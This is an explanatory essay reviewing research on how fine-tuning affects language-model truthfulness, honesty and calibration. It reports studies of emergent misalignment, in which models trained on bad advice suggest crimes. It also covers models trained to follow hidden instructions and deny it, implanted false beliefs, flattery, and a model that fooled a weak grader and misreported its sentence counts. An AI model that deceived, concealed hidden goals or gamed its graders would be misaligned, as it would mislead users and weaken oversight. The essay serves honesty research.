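Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on true answers about some topics made its answers much more truthful on topics left out of the training. If fine-tuning changed only a model's tone, training it on true answers about superstitions would not make its answers about health or law more accurate. They ran the test as part of their case for the persona hypothesis, which holds that a model has learned from web text to represent a truthful kind of writer and that fine-tuning can select that writer.

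### Learning from true and false answers

Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant model built on LLaMA, on true answers to about 650 of the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*. They kept the other 164 for testing. No training answer supplied a fact that a test question needed. For example, learning that blood type has no effect on personality doesn't help a model judge whether one cold day disproves global warming.

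Another copy of the model learned false answers to the same questions. Two more learned correct answers from ordinary question sets, the quiz collection TriviaQA and the reading-comprehension collection MS MARCO. The researchers also tested the models on 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, BigBench. The figures are percentages of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench, human judges |
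|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True TruthfulQA answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False TruthfulQA answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on true answers nearly doubled the score on *TruthfulQA*, while training on false ones cut it to a quarter. The same people wrote both sets of answers, so a difference in tone probably doesn't explain the result. In a stricter test, the researchers left a whole group of topics out of training, such as health, law, economics and other specialised fields. Scores on the omitted topics still rose almost to the level of a model trained on every topic.

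Joshi and colleagues also used a simulation to show how a model could acquire such a persona. Simulated writers produced calculations with invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false one subtraction, a reliable writer would usually give 5 for 3 and 2, and an unreliable one would usually give 1. The researchers trained a small transformer on these calculations, then tested it on a new writer whom it had seen use three of the four operators correctly. The model gave the true result for the fourth operator only if its training data contained other writers who were reliable on all four. When each of those other writers was reliable on just two operators, with little overlap between writers, the model gave false results for the new writer.

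The model's internal activations contained both the true and the false results. Simple classifiers could read either one much more accurately than the result of an unrelated operation. Fine-tuning might therefore only have to change which answer the model outputs. If so, it could improve answers on topics the fine-tuning never covered, provided the model had already stored the right answer.

Every sum in this world carried its writer's name, and reliable writers were reliable about nearly everything. Real sources are less consistent across subjects. A newspaper can report council budgets carefully but repeat doubtful claims in its health column, and training on many such newspapers would do less to encourage a model to form one truthful persona for all subjects.

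### What a high TruthfulQA score can hide

Lin and colleagues built *TruthfulQA* to look for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. They drafted questions that some people would get wrong and dropped those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them on GPT-3.

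Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror reflects light and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The larger model had learned more about what people say, including their superstitions, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model hasn't learned the true answer.

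This makes the benchmark a good place to look for a truthful persona, but also easy to exploit. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many of its questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the correct answer. A model could learn to contradict the question without knowing anything about the subject. It would then correctly answer "no" when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, but would give the same answer, incorrectly, when asked whether aspirin can help during one.

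The held-out topics don't rule out this shortcut, because questions about health and questions about fairy tales can share the same trick. About a fifth of the training questions produced the full gain. One would expect this if fine-tuning selects an existing persona, but a model would also learn a habit of contradiction quickly. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark only for models that had seen none of its questions. They suspected that even putting a few examples in the prompt would overstate how truthful a model is in real use.

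On BigBench, which gives some idea of how much of the gain carries over, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points either way. Training on false answers lowered it by more than 23 points.

Training on TriviaQA's correct answers lowered the *TruthfulQA* score from 39.0 to 24.4, and human judges found a similar fall. Joshi and colleagues chose TriviaQA as a control because its questions have no popular false answer, so a correct answer reveals little about what kind of writer produced it. The TriviaQA result matters most for verified biographies, because a biography that gives Lindqvist's birthplace is much more like a quiz answer than a rebuttal of a myth. If the persona hypothesis is right, training on true statements of this kind may be a poor way to select a truthful writer.

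### Bad advice spreads widely

There is better evidence that models represent kinds of writer, but it comes from training on bad text. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on deliberately insecure computer code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with ordinary advice. At OpenAI, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and gave it 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank,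 starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Models trained on the correct answers did not show this misalignment. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, so errors don't have to be obvious for a model to generalise from them. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad text to copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on something the model already represents.

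They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds, in web text, mainly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested more directly whether the bad character exists before fine-tuning. The researchers found a small set of internal directions in the original model that four unrelated fields of training data shared. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and amplifying them in a model without the bad training raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

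Misalignment in these studies means malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, which is different from getting facts wrong. One can increase without the other. Strengthening the dubious-character feature in GPT-4o made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them.

Honesty also suffers, though less. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, while the model's score on the honesty test by Ren and colleagues fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's activations towards honesty as it answered. Its honesty score rose to at least 74.6%, higher than before fine-tuning, but more than 20% of its answers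 were still misaligned.

### An honest mistake is a different signal

The writer's apparent intention seems to matter more than the error itself. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same insecure code, presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code now appeared to come from a teacher demonstrating a flaw rather than from someone slipping it into a customer's program.

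Most errors that a fact-checker corrects look like slips of memory, as when a draft wrongly puts Lindqvist's birth in Stockholm. Such slips differ from the errors in the experiments on bad advice, so those experiments can't show that leaving slips in a training set would make a model less truthful about everything else.

Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, tested errors closer to this kind. They had Qwen 2.5 32B read 400 blog posts, reason about each author's gender and give a final answer, which was wrong 29% of the time. They made two training sets from the 284 correct transcripts, one with the transcripts unchanged and one with only the final answer reversed. The sets therefore differed in a single detail, like two biographies that differ only in whether they say Uppsala or Stockholm.

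Training on true answers and training on false answers usually had nearly identical effects on other topics. On questions about topics that Chinese models censor, both made the model repeat the Communist Party's framing about 14 points less often. The same was true of versions trained on the model's own unedited right and wrong answers. Results were similar overall with other training methods, including DPO on matched pairs, and with a second model.

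The false answer might have had little effect because the model didn't treat it as false. Africa and Pfau therefore selected 34 persuasive transcripts that reached the wrong answer. A classifier could still recover the author's true gender from the model's activations 74% of the time. Training on these transcripts made the model slightly more likely to repeat the party's framing, but didn't change its score on the test by Ren and colleagues.

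This is a serious problem for the strong version of the persona hypothesis, in which any false training answer pushes the model towards imitating an unreliable writer. But the experiment is narrow. Guessing a blogger's gender is an odd task, and one reversed word at the end of a long transcript gives a model little to learn from, although most corrections in a biography are about as small.

### Whether correct text has an equal and opposite effect

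Fine-tuning on correct text can quickly undo the damage from training on bad text. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1% within 35 training steps, or about 120 examples by their count. Correct health advice, though from a different field, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites later work on other quick ways to restore a model.

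Retraining on health advice stopped the model's malicious behavior in conversation but only partly corrected the original fault. The model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Verified biographies might similarly improve a model's general conduct without correcting its mistakes about medicine.

Restoring a damaged model is also different from improving a sound one. Llama 3.3 70B gave no misaligned answers before its training on financial advice, so correct advice could not have lowered the rate. Factual accuracy has plenty of room to improve, but the small gain and large loss on BigBench suggest that true answers raise it less than false answers lower it. This may be because an assistant model already writes mostly like a reliable source, so true answers change it only a little while false answers can change it a lot.

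The share of bad text needed to cause misalignment depends on the field. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only once 75% of the code was insecure. The dubious-character feature became more active when only 5% of a set was bad, before the model's answers showed any change. They advise developers to prioritize checking data used near the end of training.

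That is a good argument for checking, though mainly as protection against a contaminated training set. It doesn't mean that reducing honest errors from 3% to 1% will make the model noticeably more truthful. Even harmless text can have side effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on benign text written by people, the model became slightly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps.

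### Training a model to own up

Other researchers train for honesty directly. In a typical example from an Anthropic dataset, the model has hidden instructions to play an experienced mechanic who dismisses grinding brakes as normal wear. The user asks whether it has any deceptive goals, and the model learns to reproduce an answer that discloses the instructions. If honesty is a general trait, training on enough examples like this should also make the model more honest about unrelated subjects.

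Anthropic compared such methods in November 2025 on 32 models with different forms of dishonesty, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of the study, reports that fine-tuning on generic honesty data raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. With training only on self-reports in an ordinary chat format, the rate reached 52%.

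Researchers had made most of these models dishonest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies models whose dishonesty came from their developers' own training. Qwen models often refuse to discuss the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or make false statements about them, but they occasionally answer correctly. The team collected 90 questions on such subjects and more than 1,500 facts that a good set of answers would contain.

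The researchers fine-tuned two of these models on honesty examples unrelated to China. For the smaller, Qwen3-VL-8B, they then pooled ten answers to each question and counted a fact if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The share of facts counted rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so they must already have been stored in the model. Neither this method nor any other the researchers tried eliminated false answers.

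The improvement may have causes other than an honest disposition. Training on the Alpaca instructions and answers also made the models more truthful, though less so than training on the honesty data. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that almost any further fine-tuning may partly undo the censorship. But when they kept the Alpaca questions and used answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, the training no longer made the models more truthful. The original answers may therefore have passed on some attitudes from the Western model that wrote them.

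### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from everything else a developer rewards. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answered a request as usual, then received a further message requesting a confession. The confession was a report of which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it had followed them, and where the model was uncertain. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty alone, and admitting a fault never lowered the reward for the answer.

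In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the real counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI's model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. It would mean the model confessed to 91% of its violations if it broke its instructions half the time, but 78% if it did so a fifth of the time. OpenAI also trained a control model without confessions, but its announcement doesn't give that model's rate, so we can't tell from the 4.4% how much the training achieved.

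In a more informative experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool, both for the answers and for the confessions. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was easier than inventing a story that would satisfy the grader.

Most of the failures came from confusion, such as failing to detect a mistake in an answer. A confession can therefore reveal that the model made up the Portuguese engineer's birthplace only if something inside the model distinguishes the invention from a memory. Confessing also does not correct the birthplace, because the method reports bad answers without preventing them.

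### Honest about itself, wrong about the world

Honesty training can even make a model less truthful. In *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) studied self-report fine-tuning, in which the model answers a factual question, wrongly in half the examples, and then says whether its answer was true. They trained GPT-4.1 on roughly a thousand such examples and tested it in a very different role, as a tutor with a secret instruction such as getting the student's email address. The trained model reliably revealed the secret when questioned.

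It also gave wrong answers to 48% of a set of factual questions. The researchers had chosen questions that the original model answered correctly, and the original model missed 9% of them on a new attempt. To learn to admit false answers, the model had to practice giving them, and the habit of giving false answers also carried over to other questions. According to Chaurasia and colleagues, the method doesn't work without this practice.

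One attempt to avoid the problem used the model's own mistakes in training instead of wrong answers from elsewhere. The error rate on facts dropped to 11%, but the honesty no longer transferred well. When instructed to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, the version trained on outside errors admitted a mistake 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For the version trained on its own errors, the difference was 5 points. Tests supported neither of two possible explanations. All the results come from one model, mostly from single training runs.

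Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work*, found that a model can learn to confess without accurately reporting what it did. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey coded instructions hidden in a request and to deny having done so. At first the model obeyed 81% of these instructions and almost never admitted it. After self-report fine-tuning, its confession rate rose to 59%, but it now followed only 8% of the hidden instructions, and it confessed to following one in 28% of the conversations that contained none.

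When asked whether it was pursuing a side-objective, the model replied that its last answer was not the truth. This is a stock reply from its training examples, so the habit came from them. Training on just 500 ordinary Alpaca examples also reduced the model's obedience to its hidden instructions to 8%, so the honesty data was not uniquely able to remove the hidden behaviour. Anthropic's comparison included models of this type, but Basani and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't report whether they still followed their hidden instructions after honesty training. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models that had lost the behaviour they were supposed to conceal.

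This objection applies less to the censored Qwen models, because Casademunt and colleagues scored them on whether they stated particular facts correctly. A stock confession would have received no credit.

### Repeating a fact and relying on it

A model that writes "Uppsala" after training on the corrected biography may have changed what it treats as true, or it may have learned only a response to one question. *Did you lie?* (2026) makes the same distinction with a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model could have come to believe this, it could be lying while still representing the sky as blue, or it could be producing the sentence as a reflex, without treating it as true or false.

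Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The original researchers had usually checked only that the deceptive behaviour appeared. Cooney, Africa and Irving then built 13 models and looked for the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning.

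Direct questions can't show whether a model relies on Lindqvist's connection to Uppsala or has learned only the sentence that states it. It would be better to ask which city's archives to search for her baptism, or whether she grew up in the Swedish capital. A model that relies on the connection should answer these correctly even though the biography never mentions them, while one that has learned only the sentence may send the user to Stockholm.

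Researchers who want to implant a fact more deeply often use synthetic documents. They generate many articles, reports and conversations that take the claim for granted, and train the model on these instead of on direct questions and answers. They hope that training on the claim in many settings will lead the model to use it in its reasoning.

Even so, further training can weaken implanted material. Basani tested a model that had learned from synthetic documents to flatter its users. The model flattered them in 22 of 25 conversations before self-report fine-tuning and in none afterward. In a separate test, another model had learned the false claim that Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. It endorsed the claim 77% of the time across 48 questions, but only 29% of the time after further training on ordinary Alpaca examples.

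These are small, informal tests, and the Sheeran claim conflicts with much of what a model learns in pretraining. A correct birthplace for an obscure hydrologist would conflict with less of that material, so it might last longer. But developers usually run more than one round of fine-tuning, and a correction that passes the first test could still disappear in the next round.

### What carries over

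Training on some topics doesn't give the model new knowledge about others in any of these experiments. If a model learned nothing about the engineer in pretraining, it has no facts about the engineer to draw on, even with a more truthful persona.

The best-supported effect is that models more often give correct answers they had already learned. The results for the censored models are the clearest example, and *TruthfulQA* probably provides another. In both cases, the model has also learned a false answer that it gives instead of the true one, such as a government's version of events or a popular myth. Most sentences in a biography have no such competing answer, which may be why TriviaQA's correct answers didn't help.

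A habitual way of answering also spreads easily to other topics, and it can look like honesty. The model that admits to things it never did has learned such a habit, and so has a model that answers no to every question about heart attacks. Only questions to which the habitual answer is wrong can reveal either habit.

Honesty is also probably not a single trait inside a model. If all lies had the same internal signature, a detector trained on some kinds should recognise the rest. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors did barely better than models that were only prompted to spot lies.

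For a developer, the choice of subjects therefore matters as much as the checking. As with Gekhman and colleagues' half-known facts, the most promising subjects are people about whom the base model has stored the truth but often repeats a common mistake.

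## Whether careful writing teaches a model how sure to be

A model that repeats a common mistake does less harm if its wording shows doubt. Journalists often use phrases like "reportedly", "probably" and "police believe" to separate what they have confirmed from what somebody said, so a model trained on enough journalism might learn to hedge in the right places.

### Three signals that can disagree

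Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence by the probability it gives an answer, the percentage it states when asked how sure it is, or its use of words such as "probably". A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the other two.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured all three on multiple-choice exam questions. One of their models was Gemma 3 27B, an open assistant model from Google. They first gave it the questions as plain text, then in the chat format that assistants normally use. These are its calibration errors (ECE, where lower is better):

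| Signal | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Stated percentage | 0.547 | 0.677 |
| Words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.526 | 0.456 |

The words became better calibrated and the other two signals became worse, although the model's parameters were the same. The values in the lower two rows are high partly because the model had to rate all four options separately, and three were wrong. A model that claimed complete certainty about every option would score 0.75, so the stated percentages in the chat format were nearly useless.

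The chat format matters partly because models express more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer appears as the user's. Across six models, the gap in confidence expressed in words averaged 27 points.

### Whose doubt a hedge expresses

Gao's mismatch also applies to doubt, because a journalist's hedge reflects the journalist's evidence rather than what the model has learned. Suppose a reporter with one unnamed source writes in the morning that a minister has "reportedly" resigned. By evening the minister has confirmed it, and thousands of articles report it. A model pretrained on those articles has learned the fact well, but fine-tuning on the morning's article trains it to hedge. Fine-tuning on the Lindqvist biography does the opposite, training the model to state flatly a birthplace it has barely learned.

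Another problem with "reportedly" is that it makes a claim about a source. If the prompt contains no parish records and the model writes "according to parish records" about the Portuguese engineer's birthplace, the phrase is false even if the birthplace is right. "Probably" can at least accurately describe the model's own uncertainty.

No published study appears to have trained a model on journalists' hedges and then checked whether the model's hedges match its accuracy. The nearest evidence comes from finished assistants trained on many kinds of writing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions without asking how sure they were. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges were somewhat informative.

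The models' wording was only a weak guide to whether their answers were right. The researchers measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.5, and the models' wording scored 0.56. The researchers also asked each question with a vital detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the models guessed at the detail and got the answer wrong, they hedged 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The study may understate what the wording conveys, because the prompt asked for concise answers and the raters put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement.

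A model's hedges could still reflect its internal confidence even when that confidence is misplaced. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared how confident models were in a claim with how decisively they worded it, and found that the models they tested matched the two poorly. Their test takes hedges in their usual human sense, but a model might consistently use "perhaps" for some other level of confidence. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) allows for this by defining the value of a hedge as the accuracy of the answers that contain it.

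Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, took a similar approach with internal confidence, which they estimated from how rarely a model's repeated answers contradicted each other. They worked out how confident a model was when it used each hedge on one set of questions, then used those values to predict its confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 11 points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on other sets. Most of the 13 models seemed to rank their hedges in a fairly stable order, but for many of them this came largely from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore treat a hedge as a weak warning, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly"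 is a poor guide to the model's confidence.

### What fine-tuning does to calibration

Base models start out well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, this confidence closely matched their accuracy on both trivia and mathematics.

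The reason resembles the one Kalai and colleagues gave, that correcting miscalibrated probabilities lowers the pretraining loss. Nakkiran and colleagues add the condition that the model must be able to anticipate which answer it will give. It often cannot do this when it has to reason through a problem first, and the models did become miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step.

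SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so it doesn't necessarily damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, and the one trained only with SFT was better calibrated than the one trained with SFT and then DPO. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with the assistants built from them. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73% on average, but calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Developers had used several kinds of training on those assistants, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase in ECE came from SFT.

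Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably causes some miscalibration. In one setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard SFT worsened the Brier score of a model's stated confidence by 14.7 points on TruthfulQA. The direction of the error can depend on how confidence is measured. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that after SFT, confidence measured by token probabilities tended to become too high, while confidence measured by the consistency of outputs tended to become too low.

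Training a model on facts it already knows can worsen its calibration. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort multiple-choice science questions into known and unknown. They trained Llama 3 8B on six mixtures of equal size, from all unknown to all known. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, both on similar questions and on two other question sets. Accuracy followed no clear pattern.

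When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until it exceeded 85% for right and wrong answers alike. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85 after training on unknown questions and 0.77 after known ones. Training on known questions also worsened calibration in three other models and on open-ended medical questions.

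The SFT loss explains much of this. When a model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, that answer is its top choice, but the loss is still −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Raising the probability to 99% cuts the loss to 0.01 without changing the answer. Further training on known facts therefore mostly makes the model more confident, and that confidence carries over to questions it gets wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues showed that leaving out facts a model doesn't know can prevent false statements, but the model may make its remaining false statements with more confidence. That isn't a reason to add obscure birthplaces to the training data, because learning one doesn't help the model with other questions, whereas an unknown science question may teach a way of reasoning that does. Removing known examples doesn't reliably improve calibration either. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them,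 calibration improved on one question set and worsened on another. Stopping training early looks more promising, since both the forgetting in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments and the overconfidence discussed here grew with longer training.

Wang and colleagues' own remedy, CogCalib, keeps all the data. During training, it treats low-loss examples as material the model has already learned and adds a term that discourages extreme confidence on them. It trains on the other examples as usual. In one version, ECE on the science questions fell from 0.112 to 0.025, with accuracy at 85.6% compared with 84.8% for ordinary SFT. Applying the term to every example lowered accuracy, so the gain depends on identifying what the model has already learned.

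### Targets from the model's own record

The most direct way to teach a model how sure to be is to measure how often it is right and train it to report that. In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question, using its own accuracy on that type of question as the target. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite the work as evidence that a model can learn to state probabilities that correlate well with its accuracy.

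Refusal-aware tuning trains a model only to choose between answering and declining. *R-Tuning* (2023) uses a method much like Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" experiment, and reports that the habit of declining carries over to other tasks.

However, a yes-or-no label doesn't record how often the model answers correctly. If a model names an engineer's correct birthplace 40% of the time and is tested once, chance decides whether the training set marks the question as known. Questions about two equally obscure engineers can then receive opposite labels. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies such conflicts between similar questions as one reason models trained this way refuse questions they could have answered.

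Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to express degrees of doubt in whole paragraphs. They sampled many of its answers to each request, had a stronger model merge them into one paragraph that expressed how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama on these paragraphs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which another model stood in for a reader. It read each paragraph Llama wrote and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer.

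This reward favours hedging by the right amount. In the example of the engineer's birthplace, the chances are 40% for Porto, 35% for Braga and 25% for Coimbra. If the paragraph conveys those odds and the reader adopts them, the average reward is −1.08. If the paragraph states flatly that he was born in Porto, and the reader puts 98% on Porto and 1% on each of the others, the average is −2.77.

Band and colleagues also trained models for accuracy alone, which is the closest available comparison to training on fact-checked text. They checked eight answers by hand against Wikipedia, used these as worked examples in Llama's prompt, and fine-tuned Llama on the answers it then produced. Even after further reinforcement learning for correctness, this model was much worse calibrated than the one trained to express doubt, and no more accurate. The result held on biographies, which neither model had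 trained on. They checked only those eight examples, so this is a weak test of verified text, but it shows that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to teach calibration.

Calibration holds only on average. In the paper's sample biography of Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the model trained to express doubt generated the words "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", though he was born in South Africa. It also gave 90% confidence that he had won design awards including the Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism.

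### Paying for accurate confidence

For short answers, developers can reward a stated number directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier penalty:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the model answers "Porto", which has a 40% chance of being right, it earns 0.16 on average by stating 40%, nothing by stating 0%, and −0.20 by stating 100%. In general, the model does best by stating the true probability $p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

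*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty in this formula could reward deliberate mistakes, because the penalty has no upper limit. Stating 40% for Porto would then earn 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, while naming a city the model knows is wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0. Band and colleagues can use a logarithm safely because their reward depends on the probability given to the true answer, so a model gains nothing by offering a false one.

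If a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, whether one answer is right or wrong is a noisy measure of that chance. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) therefore samples several answers to each question and rewards the model for stating a confidence close to the share that were right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning still can't reward a confidence of 40% if the model never states one, a problem similar to Goldberg's worry about "I don't know". Some initial SFT on a wide range of confidence levels could teach the model to state the ones it never uses.

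### Turning ten answers into one hedged sentence

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) use only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They sample ten answers to each question, measure how much each answer agrees with the others, add a hedge that matches that level of agreement, and train the model on the resulting answers. The procedure below follows theirs, except that step 4 adds a fact-checker.

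1. Ask the model ten times where the Portuguese engineer was born. It says Porto four times, Braga three times and Coimbra three times.
2. Take one of the Porto answers and split it into two claims: he was born in Portugal, and he was born in Porto.
3. Compare each claim with the other nine answers. All nine fit Portugal and three fit Porto, so the model's confidence is 100% in the country and 33% in the city.
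4. Correct these figures using other people whose birthplaces a fact-checker has established. Suppose that claims with full agreement proved true 96% of the time, and claims with about 33% agreement only 25% of the time.
5. Write the training answer: "He was born in Portugal. My best guess for the city is Porto, but there is only about a one in four chance that this is right."

Eikema and colleagues repeat their procedure for every sampled answer, so the answers naming Braga and Coimbra get hedges too. The trained model should then name the three cities about as often as before and change only the wording of its answers.

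In their tests, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 for how well its wording matched its internal confidence, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Asking for hedges in the prompt raised the score to 0.58, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.78. The fine-tuned model scored nearly as well on two question sets it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy on the original set fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

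The words used to express confidence can mislead. The conversion table turns a confidence of 25% into "unlikely", but "It is unlikely that he was born in Porto" sounds like evidence against Porto, even though Porto is the model's best guess. Confidence below 10% becomes "impossible", a word that appeared in about a third of the fine-tuned model's answers. A human editor would probably replace such a sentence with "I don't know".

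### *Think Through Uncertainty*

Long answers are harder, because each claim needs its own level of confidence. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to attach a score to each sentence. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, go down to single claims with a method they call CURE. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an assistant model, and trained it in stages:

1. In SFT, the model learns to reason about a request, then list atomic claims with a confidence for each. An automatic checker compares the claims with retrieved evidence, and a larger model corrects the confidence figures in the training examples. Supported claims get more than 0.8, unclear ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0.
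2. Reinforcement learning makes the claims relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
3. DPO then trains confidence. Both answers in a pair make the same claims, but the preferred one has corrected confidence figures and reasoning about them.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning rewards true claims. Each claim adds 0.4 if it is true and costs 0.6 if it is false. This reward doesn't act on the words and numbers that express confidence, so it shouldn't undo the previous stage.

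After training, the system can drop claims below a chosen confidence level and show its confidence beside the claims it keeps. Like Goldberg's scoring scheme, the last reward discourages guessing, because making a claim increases the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true.

The table compares CURE's accuracy with that of L2RF, an earlier method that used reinforcement learning to improve factual accuracy. The AUROC rows show how well confidence separated true claims from false ones.

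| | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims, L2RF | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| True claims, CURE | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |
| AUROC, original model | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| AUROC, CURE | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

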